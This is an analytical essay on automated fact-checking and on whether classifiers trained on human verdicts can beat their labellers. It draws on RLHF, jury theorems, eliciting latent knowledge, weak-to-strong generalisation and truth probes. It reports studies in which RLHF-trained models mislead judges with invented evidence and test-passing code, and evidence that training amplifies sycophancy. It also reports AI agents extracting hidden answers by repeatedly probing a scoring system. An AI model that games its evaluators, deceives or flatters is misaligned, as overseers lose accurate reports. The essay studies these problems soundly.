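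The total of 39 depends on how many questions Full Fact asked, so it isn't an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google made a similar complaint about the interface and added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and consistently got correct answers. But it did so after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the chatbots could already find Full Fact's articles online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

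The results were better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", although Russia had shelled it. Every chatbot corrected that premise, and on average they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a false story less often than ordinary search engines did. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

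All 30 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected every premise would have scored perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots resist propaganda, but it can't show how often they wrongly deny a true story. The questions were also all in English, and NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese.

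### Old claims and contested claims

Evidence on older claims is usually easy to find, and mistakes have other causes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics, but some gave outdated information as if it were current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. More searching would probably help with the outdated answers, but the chatbots also need to recognise when a question has different answers in Scotland and England.

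Tests on old claims can make an automated fact-checker look more accurate than it is, because other people's verdicts on those claims are already online. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites two tests of early versions of ChatGPT, which correctly judged 72% of 12,000 political claims from PolitiFact but identified all 20 myths in a set about Alzheimer's disease. Doctors had presumably been correcting those myths for years.

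Most of the chatbots' errors were about uncontested facts. People won't keep disputing that a computer generated the Ryanair picture, and chatbots got it wrong because the evidence was briefly hard to find. NPR's false stories are similar. Full Fact's questions about asylum seekers concern a contested policy, but Full Fact could write down the correct answers in advance. The best evidence about contested claims comes from the ones that divided RealTiCheck's professionals, and the program seems to be weaker on those.

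### True but misleading claims

Some news stories are disputed even though every sentence in them is accurate. In *The Media Very Rarely Lies* (Astral Codex Ten, December 2022), Scott Alexander argued that news outlets, even fringe ones, rarely make up facts, and that they mislead mostly by reporting true facts and leaving out others that would change the picture. He answered readers' counterexamples in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*.

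One counterexample was an article on Infowars, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's website, headlined "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook". The FBI's crime statistics did list no murders in Sandy Hook for the year of the school shooting there, because the FBI compiles those figures from local police reports and the state police had investigated the shooting. Another was a *New York Times* report that an Iraqi defector said he had worked on secret weapons facilities. He did say so, and government experts called his information reliable, but a later article suggested that he was lying.

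Alexander concluded that nobody can remove misinformation mechanically by banning false statements, because someone still has to judge which true facts matter and which studies are sound. He rejected the theory that the government faked the Sandy Hook school shooting because a quirk in the FBI's statistics is far more likely. He called this "an obviously correct judgment call, but a judgment call nevertheless".

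Some readers replied that his point was too obvious to be worth making, or that he used a very narrow definition of lying. The Infowars headline shows the problem, because a table with a zero in it is not an FBI statement that nobody was killed. Another reader pointed out that a court had ordered Jones to pay $965 million for claiming that the shooting was a hoax and the bereaved parents were actors. Alexander's defence of one article doesn't cover those claims. He also accepted that another Infowars article contained a fake history of the Illuminati, though he said Infowars hadn't invented it. Other critics say outlets regularly state plain falsehoods, such as that there is "no evidence" for something when there is some.

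These objections weaken the claim that outlets very rarely lie, but they do less to weaken the conclusion about banning falsehoods. As one commenter noted, the argument against mechanical rules holds whether or not one accepts Alexander's definition of a lie. It requires only that many misleading stories contain no false sentences, and his examples make that plausible.

Given the claim "FBI statistics list no murders in Sandy Hook that year", RealTiCheck would find good sources confirming the number and should correctly return "supported", but readers would still come away with a false belief. To catch this, a program would have to identify what the sentence is meant to suggest, find the missing fact about the state police, and determine that the omission matters. Every news story leaves things out, so the last step depends on what a reader needs to know, and people with different politics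 will often disagree about that.

According to the American Press Institute, PolitiFact's journalists ask whether a claim is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker has proved it, and how they have handled similar claims before. PolitiFact rates a partly accurate statement with important omissions Half True, and one that has a little truth but leaves out critical facts Mostly False. But Lim found that fact-checkers agree least on these ratings. A classifier trained on them would learn one organisation's view of how much an omission matters, while one trained on plain true-or-false labels would have no category for partly true statements with important omissions.

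FactCheck.org, another American organisation, doesn't use a true-false scale like PolitiFact's. A program could also explain the missing context without giving a rating, but this is still difficult for language models. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the outline of a research competition, reports that fact-checking articles written by language models lag considerably behind those of experts, mainly because the models fail to build a coherent argument from the evidence.

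## The argument that labels inherit the difficulty of human judgement

A program trained on PolitiFact's ratings learns to rate statements as PolitiFact would, including those that other fact-checkers rate differently. Many people suspect that every classifier trained on human verdicts has this problem and can be no better at hard cases than the people who labelled its examples. *Supervision and truth* (Sam, 2024) begins with a program that tells bicycles from motorcycles. Labellers make mistakes, and even careful ones may hesitate over an e-bike or a Vespa. Labels for truth are harder to collect. A person can tell that a Reddit comment recommending glue on pizza is a joke, but a deadpan joke is worded much like sincere advice, and Google's AI search summaries confused the two.

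Nobody seriously disputes the glue, though. For contested cases, the argument goes like this:

1. In contested cases, the only labels are human verdicts.
2. Training rewards a classifier for matching those verdicts, not for being right.
3. The verdicts are divided or wrong.
4. Nothing in training corrects them.

Therefore, on contested cases, the classifier is no more reliable than its judges.

### Disputes that a measurement later settles

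In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, until surveys of the ocean floor in the 1960s changed their minds. Satellites now measure the movement, which is a few centimetres a year. A classifier trained on geologists' verdicts from 1950 would have labelled Wegener's claim false, but one trained on satellite measurements would not need those verdicts.

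Premise 1 is false for some contested cases, because engineers can take old disputes that a measurement or a newly found document has settled and label them with what turned out to be true. The formulas that beat clinicians and admissions committees were fitted to outcomes in this way.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, want those rewards to come from outcomes in the environment. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that relying on experts' opinions instead "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because a program can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. If engineers rewarded a chess program for winning games, rather than for playing moves that a grandmaster likes, it might learn good moves that the grandmaster would have called blunders.

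Outcomes can settle disputes over missing evidence and correct mistakes that many people share, such as the geologists'. They don't help two people who have read the same post and disagree about what "hateful" means. Moral disputes often mix the two kinds of disagreement. Research on how widowers feel after learning that a doctor lied to them might settle the argument for people who disagreed only about the lie's consequences. Outcomes can also arrive too late for a moderator who has to decide about a post today.

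### Training on approval

Premise 2 is true of the usual training method. The loss formula compares the classifier's score with the label, not with the truth. How much harm this does depends on how often labels are wrong, and on whether a program can earn a good label without being right. Language models have the most opportunity to do this, because they write the answers that people judge.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Engineers train a classifier, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

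Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes answers better or only more convincing. Their models either answered questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The answer keys came from readers without a time limit for the passages and from long lists of tests for the programs.

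They used two reward models for the passages. One was trained on verdicts on similar answers, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because judges also relied mostly on simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that judges approved, before training | After training |
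|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a judge was likely to try. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

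Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in this experiment, which had looked like strong evidence that training on approval teaches a model to mislead. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The language model saw only the first few hundred words, which were not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

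They then gave both programs the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. They report on ICLR Blogposts that training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

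The corrected experiment suggests that the problem described in premise 2 does little harm when whoever approves an answer can check it. The reward model was given the passage, so answering correctly was an effective way for the language model to score well. In a contested case, the judge often has nothing to check the answer against.

People may also prefer wrong answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and defined sycophancy as agreeing with that belief. They proved that, when training pushes only gently towards high rewards, sycophancy increases if the reward model tends to score answers that agree higher than answers that correct the user, and that bias among the raters can produce this difference in scores.

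A model trained on human preferences can be considerably less reliable than the raters who supplied them. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with a false belief in 60% of comparisons, and the answers differ in no other way. In the usual mathematical model of such comparisons, the reward for agreeing is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β measures how strongly it favours high rewards. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time at β = 1, but 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10, both above the raters' 60%.

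Reward models often score truthful answers higher than sycophantic ones. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

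The same pattern appears in moral advice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. A rater who hears only one side may find the model's answer kind and sensible. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

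### Condorcet's theorem

Premise 3 conflates disagreement among judges with error in their overall judgement. When judges are divided, the majority may still be right. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about judges who each have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and who are right or wrong independently of one another. As the (odd) number of such judges grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches certainty.

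If nine judges are each independently right 70% of the time, there are 126 ways to choose which five of them are right, so the chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17%. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine gives a 90% chance that the majority is right. The majority is therefore right much more often than any single judge, even though the votes will often be split.

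If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 27%. The majority is right less often than a single judge because voting amplifies the judges' tendency towards the right or wrong answer.

A random error is a judge's mistake that is independent of other judges' mistakes. If one of nine labellers is distracted and misreads a comment, the other eight will probably read it correctly and outvote the mistake. A shared error is a mistake that many judges make on the same case. The readers who wrote in with the wrong answer to the Monty Hall puzzle made a shared error, so more letters from them would not have corrected it.

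### How a classifier averages its labels

Premise 4 is false for random errors, because training averages them out. Suppose a newspaper's labellers click the wrong button on 30% of comments, at random. The classifier's score approaches the share of similar comments labelled "toxic", which is 70% for comments that really are toxic and 30% for the others. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore gets nearly all comments right.

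The newspaper needs only one person to label each comment if the data contain many comments of the same kind, because the classifier learns from all of them together.

A classifier can be less accurate than its labels when the labelling errors depend on what is in the comment. Suppose labellers mistake friendly teasing for abuse 60% of the time. The classifier's score for friendly teasing approaches 0.6, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it calls nearly all such comments toxic. It is hardly ever right about them, although the labels were right 40% of the time. More data of the same kind makes this worse, because it brings the scores closer to 0.6.

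Statisticians can correct some one-sided labelling errors if they know how likely each kind of mistake is. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) treats each label as a random quantity that depends on an unobserved correct verdict. Given those probabilities, one can work backwards from the labels to the likely truth. For instance, if labellers miss 60% of toxic comments but never flag a harmless one, even a comment that only 40% of them call toxic is almost certainly toxic. The probabilities are hard to find, though, because the obvious method is to compare the labels with an answer key, and contested cases have none.

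### The clinicians and their formulas

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a case in which formulas were more accurate than the judges whose ratings they were fitted to. He used the same 29 clinical psychologists and 861 patients as Dawes's later comparison. The psychologists had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire called the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the scores to predict that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. The formulas used no information about the actual diagnoses.

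In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula matched the actual diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated. Formulas fitted to half of the patients did better than their psychologists on the other half just as often, in 86% of comparisons. Those fitted to only a tenth of the patients did better on the rest in 72% of comparisons. The improvement was small, with an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

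Goldberg explained when this should happen with two equations:

- formula's correlation with the diagnoses = G × R
- psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

R measures how well the best possible formula of this kind predicts the diagnoses, and G measures how closely the psychologist's formula resembles it. S measures how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings, so it is 1 for someone who follows their formula perfectly. C measures whether the psychologist's departures from the formula reflect any insight into the diagnoses.

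The averages were G = 0.68, R = 0.46, S = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The formula's correlation is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency reduces this to 0.24, and insight adds back about 0.05, giving 0.29, close to the observed 0.28. The psychologists saw something that their formulas missed, but they lost more accuracy by applying their own methods inconsistently.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. This average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so a formula had little left to correct.

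The psychologists as a group were still much less accurate than the test scores allowed. Adding three of the scores and subtracting two others gave a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the group. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the value of a piece of information, a program that imitates them will use it badly too. The gap between the two correlations is probably a rough indication of how much such misconceptions reduced the psychologists' accuracy.

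The study is weaker evidence about contested cases than about random error. Its answer key was other clinicians' diagnoses, and it included only patients they had diagnosed as *clearly* psychotic or neurotic, which leaves out those psychiatrists would disagree about. Goldberg also marked only three of the seven patient groups as "uncontaminated", presumably because in the others the diagnosis might have depended on the test itself. In those three, the typical psychologist's correlation was between 0.15 and 0.20, compared with 0.20 to 0.43 in the other four.

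### Mistakes that judges share

Condorcet's theorem requires independent judges, and keeping them from talking to each other does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they share influences, such as evidence, concepts or a noisy courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, twelve jurors who vote in secret may all be fooled.

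Suppose that 80% of cases are clear, and each judge is right on 90% of them. The other 20% are contested, and each judge is right on only 40% of those. Within each group of cases, the judges err independently. Each judge is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%, of all cases. A majority of nine judges is right on 85% of all cases. Someone who knew only the 80% figure and applied Condorcet's theorem would expect the majority to be right on 98%.

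The theorem fails because the judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If one judge gets a case wrong, there is a 60% chance that the case is contested, so the next judge has a 40% chance of getting it wrong too, instead of the usual 20%.

| Number of judges | Majority right on clear cases | On contested cases | On all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 86% |
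| 9 | 99.9% | 27% | 85% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 80% |

Nine judges have a better overall score than one, as the last column shows, but only because they do better on the clear cases, where people hardly needed help. They do worse on the contested ones. A panel of 101 judges has the same overall score as a single judge but is wrong about almost every contested case. If the judges always voted together on contested cases, the majority would be right 40% of the time, however many judges there were.

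The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for misleading cases. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the proportion of cases in which the evidence points judges towards the truth, plus half of those in which it points neither way. In the example, this limit is 80%. *Machine Truth Serum* notes that groups of classifiers have the same problem, because their combined verdict is wrong when most of them are wrong.

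Even a single labeller's inconsistency on questions of value may not be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion, and that small changes of wording affect their answers. For example, a treatment with a "90% survival rate" sounds better than one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two are the same. If labellers' inconsistencies were random and cancelled out, removing the most inconsistent labellers should leave the average about where it was. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed them from a set of ratings of how harmful various prompts were, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

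This doesn't show that the consistent labellers were right. Someone may change an answer after thinking harder, and a prejudiced person can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that you can't tell from consistency whether people are answering the same question. One labeller may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting, so averaging their ratings doesn't measure either quality.

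### The form of the argument that survives

The original conclusion is false, because a classifier can be more or less reliable than its judges. Training removes random error, but it can also turn a slight lean towards the wrong verdict into a firm one. A better version of the argument doesn't depend on how the training works.

Suppose many judges label a disputed claim, and 60% of them call it "false". Perhaps the claim is false and each judge had a 60% chance of getting it right, or perhaps it is true and each had only a 40% chance. The labels would look the same either way, so a training method that uses only these labels must return the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them. A larger model, a different loss function or more labels from the same kind of judge can't help, because none of these provides evidence about which case is real.

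So the argument still holds for cases in which human verdicts are the only evidence about the answer. In those cases, nobody can learn from the verdicts alone whether the judges lean towards the truth. A classifier trained on their labels will usually do better than the individual judges if they do, and will otherwise usually repeat their mistake more consistently than they make it. This conclusion is weaker than the original one, but it still matters because the people most likely to want an automated judge are those who disagree about whether the human judges can be trusted.

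The argument also assumes that there is a correct answer, which labellers can get wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems need a fact about which verdict is correct that doesn't depend on the vote, but this fact need not be the kind that moral realists believe in. A norm that a society had already settled would be enough. An expressivist who thinks there is no such fact about a doctor's merciful lie can accept that labellers disagree about it without concluding that the classifier inherits a mistake.

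Realists who want to use such a classifier need some other reason to trust the judges. A geologist in 1950 could have defended the profession's verdict on Wegener by pointing to its good record on settled questions, such as which layers of rock were older, but the verdict was still wrong.

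## Learning from clear cases and judging contested ones

We can't tell from the labels on contested cases whether the judges lean towards the truth. An engineer might instead train a classifier on the many claims that people correctly agree about, such as that Paris is in France and that 17 times 23 is 391, and then apply it to disputed claims. If the classifier has learned what the true statements have in common, its verdict on a disputed claim need not depend on anyone's opinion of that claim. Similarly, a schoolgirl who learned division on small numbers can work out that 391 isn't prime even if her teacher says it is.

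Training a classifier on clear cases and then applying it to contested ones is the main hope for building a discriminator that is better than its teachers. Whether this works depends on which rule the classifier learns, since more than one can fit the clear cases.

### Green, grue and true

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds first dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

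Like everyone else, Goodman expected new emeralds to be green, not blue. He argued that the observations can't be the whole reason for this expectation, because they fit both sentences equally well. He thought people prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions that came true. Kripke later used "quus" to raise a similar problem for addition.

A classifier's training examples can fit two rules, just as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". "Grue" is an artificial rival to "green", but "what competent people believe" is a much more natural rival to "true". If engineers train only on clear cases, where competent people agree, and the agreed verdicts are right, then both rules match every label. A classifier that learns either rule will have the same loss, however many examples there are. The two rules give different verdicts only on other cases. In 1950, both would have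 fitted settled geology, but most geologists rejected Wegener's claim that continents move, so a classifier that had learned "what competent people believe" would have called it false.

Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose people are sure of all 10,000 labels, but 50 are wrong because of shared errors like the one about the Monty Hall puzzle. A classifier that always returned the true verdict would match 9,950 labels, while one that returned what people believe would match all 10,000, so training would favour the second.

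### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its best-known form in AI research. The paper describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has a camera, and an AI system runs its many sensors and motors because they are too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a video they would like.

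The video would show a diamond safely on its pedestal even if a thief had swapped the real one for a fake or hacked the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so the information must be somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues wanted to extract it with a second program, the reporter, which would use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would train the reporter on simple situations, where people can follow everything that happens, and then rely on it in complicated ones.

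They described two reporters that this training might produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, as it might, while people think of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", the direct translator finds the diamond among the points and names the place. The "human simulator" uses only the video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

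| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect forgery | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data could include the first three situations, which both reporters answer correctly, but not the last, because a person would label it incorrectly. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious which one training would produce.

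They looked for better training methods by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that a watcher hasn't thought of. A program that simulates that watcher will get the label wrong, so the direct translator will do better.

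The breaker replies with a program that simulates a more diligent watcher, who checks all hundred flaws. It matches the new labels perfectly, but still fails when an attack depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more physics. But training a predictor might capture patterns in data with much less effort than the science needed to explain them, in which case the predictor would still contain information that people lacked. Each proposal increases what people can judge, but a program could always simulate the better-informed people.

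The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. One proposal imagined a thief who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. The thief does this in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator changes abruptly from "no" to "yes". Engineers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. This fails if the predictor stores its information in something like sentences, because adding "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump as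 well.

These counterexamples show what could happen but give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case where it fails, because they want one that will still work for AI systems far more capable than people. They also found it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already computed what happened and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

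Their problem is also easier than many contested cases because they considered only questions with an unambiguous answer and assumed that the predictor contains that answer. A language model trained on public documents may contain no hidden knowledge of how the COVID-19 pandemic began, because its training data lacks the early genetic sequences that China withheld from the WHO's panel on COVID-19.

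*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a model on judgments from evaluators of varying reliability, then asks it for the verdict of an ideal one. This might produce better judgments than copying any single evaluator. But the same ambiguity arises, because examples from imperfect evaluators fit both what an ideal evaluator would conclude and what people imagine one would conclude.

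### Strong pupils with weak teachers

Researchers can't easily test whether a model outdoes its human teachers on questions that no human can answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got round this by using a small language model as the teacher. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could possibly do. Their measure was

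performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a score on a test with an answer key. If the teacher gets 70% right, the student 80% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0.

The students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. This is probably because GPT-4 had already learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on text, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions even when the teacher disagreed, which raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

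The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, with students usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Of the tasks tested, this one is the most like judging whether a post is hateful, and its "correct" labels were themselves people's preferences.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, especially late in training. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but Burns and colleagues could identify that moment only by using the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging. However, Burns and colleagues warned that a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to imitate. Future models will probably have learned from human writing a detailed representation of what people believe, so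 simulating a human may be much easier for them than simulating GPT-2.

These results date from 2023, and later work has improved on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The teacher and student models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

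The agents had no labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score. Some extracted the answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which the researchers did not anticipate. This would not work on a contested question, because there would be no answer key to score predictions against. Without an answer key, nobody could tell which of the agents' many methods had recovered 97% and which had recovered nothing.

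### Hard questions with known answers

Another set of experiments kept the labels correct and changed the difficulty of the questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. Their main model was Llama 2 70B, from Meta. They compared it with the same model trained on hard questions and with one that received no examples at all:

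supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from training on hard questions a model also gets from training on easy ones. If a model gets 50% of college-level questions right without any examples, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high-school ones, the easy training has recovered 80% of the gap. Across four collections of school science, college science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, easy training usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, even when it consisted of only eight or ten examples in the prompt. They suggested that the examples elicit knowledge the model already has, whether the examples are easy or hard.

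Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones, because people make fewer mistakes when labeling easy questions. In one test on college science, easy questions gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This is a good reason to train on clear cases. But the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

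Hase and colleagues needed correct labels to score their models, so they could test only questions that people had already answered reliably, and they said that the results might not extend to unsolved scientific questions. A college physics question is hard for most people, but physicists agree about the answer, and the model's training data probably included textbooks that explain it and may have included some of the test questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that easy-to-hard training also does worse when the data contain a pattern more conspicuous than truth.

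### Probes

The reporter in the vault uses the predictor's calculations rather than its output, and researchers can do something similar with real language models. A model processes text in a series of layers. For every word or piece of a word, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per word or piece of a word.

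A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input, instead of the model's written answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each activation. It subtracts the average activations, m, from the activations for a statement, h, multiplies each difference by its weight, and adds up the results:

s = w · (h − m), and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of 1 and 1 and weights of 2 and −1. A statement with activations 2 and 0.5 would get s = 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5, and so p = 0.92. Researchers choose the weights by training on statements labelled true or false, using the usual cross-entropy loss. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if it separates the true statements from the false ones.

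A probe might find a pattern in any large list of numbers, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the exercise on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with randomized weights. Their probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized copy. So the language model had learned something from its training that the probes could use, but this comparison doesn't establish whether that was truth or something that accompanies truth in simple statements.

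Probes that can tell true from false in simple statements can fail on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and then tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, their main model, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind of statement but had an AUROC of about 0 on the second, which means they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones.

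The probes had probably learned something like whether the city and the country go together. That matches the truth of a sentence unless the sentence contains "not", in which case it is the opposite. Like "grue", it fits all the evidence but leads to wrong verdicts on new cases. Reversing the probes' scores on negated sentences would fix the problem, but the researchers knew to do that only because they had labels for those sentences.

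In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. But they did much worse on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which is true. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Nobody disputes any of these answers. The models may be part of the problem, because probes trained directly on the harder sums didn't do well either. For the five-city sentences, part of the problem was that probes transferred poorly from similar sentences about two cities. A probe trained on the two-city sentences had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city sentences.

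Larger models do better on some of these tests. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct beat chance (an AUROC above 0.5) on all six topics, while those for Llama 2 7B did so on none. Beating chance is a low bar, but the trend suggests that stronger models represent truth more consistently. They also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on answers to exam and trivia questions.

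### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

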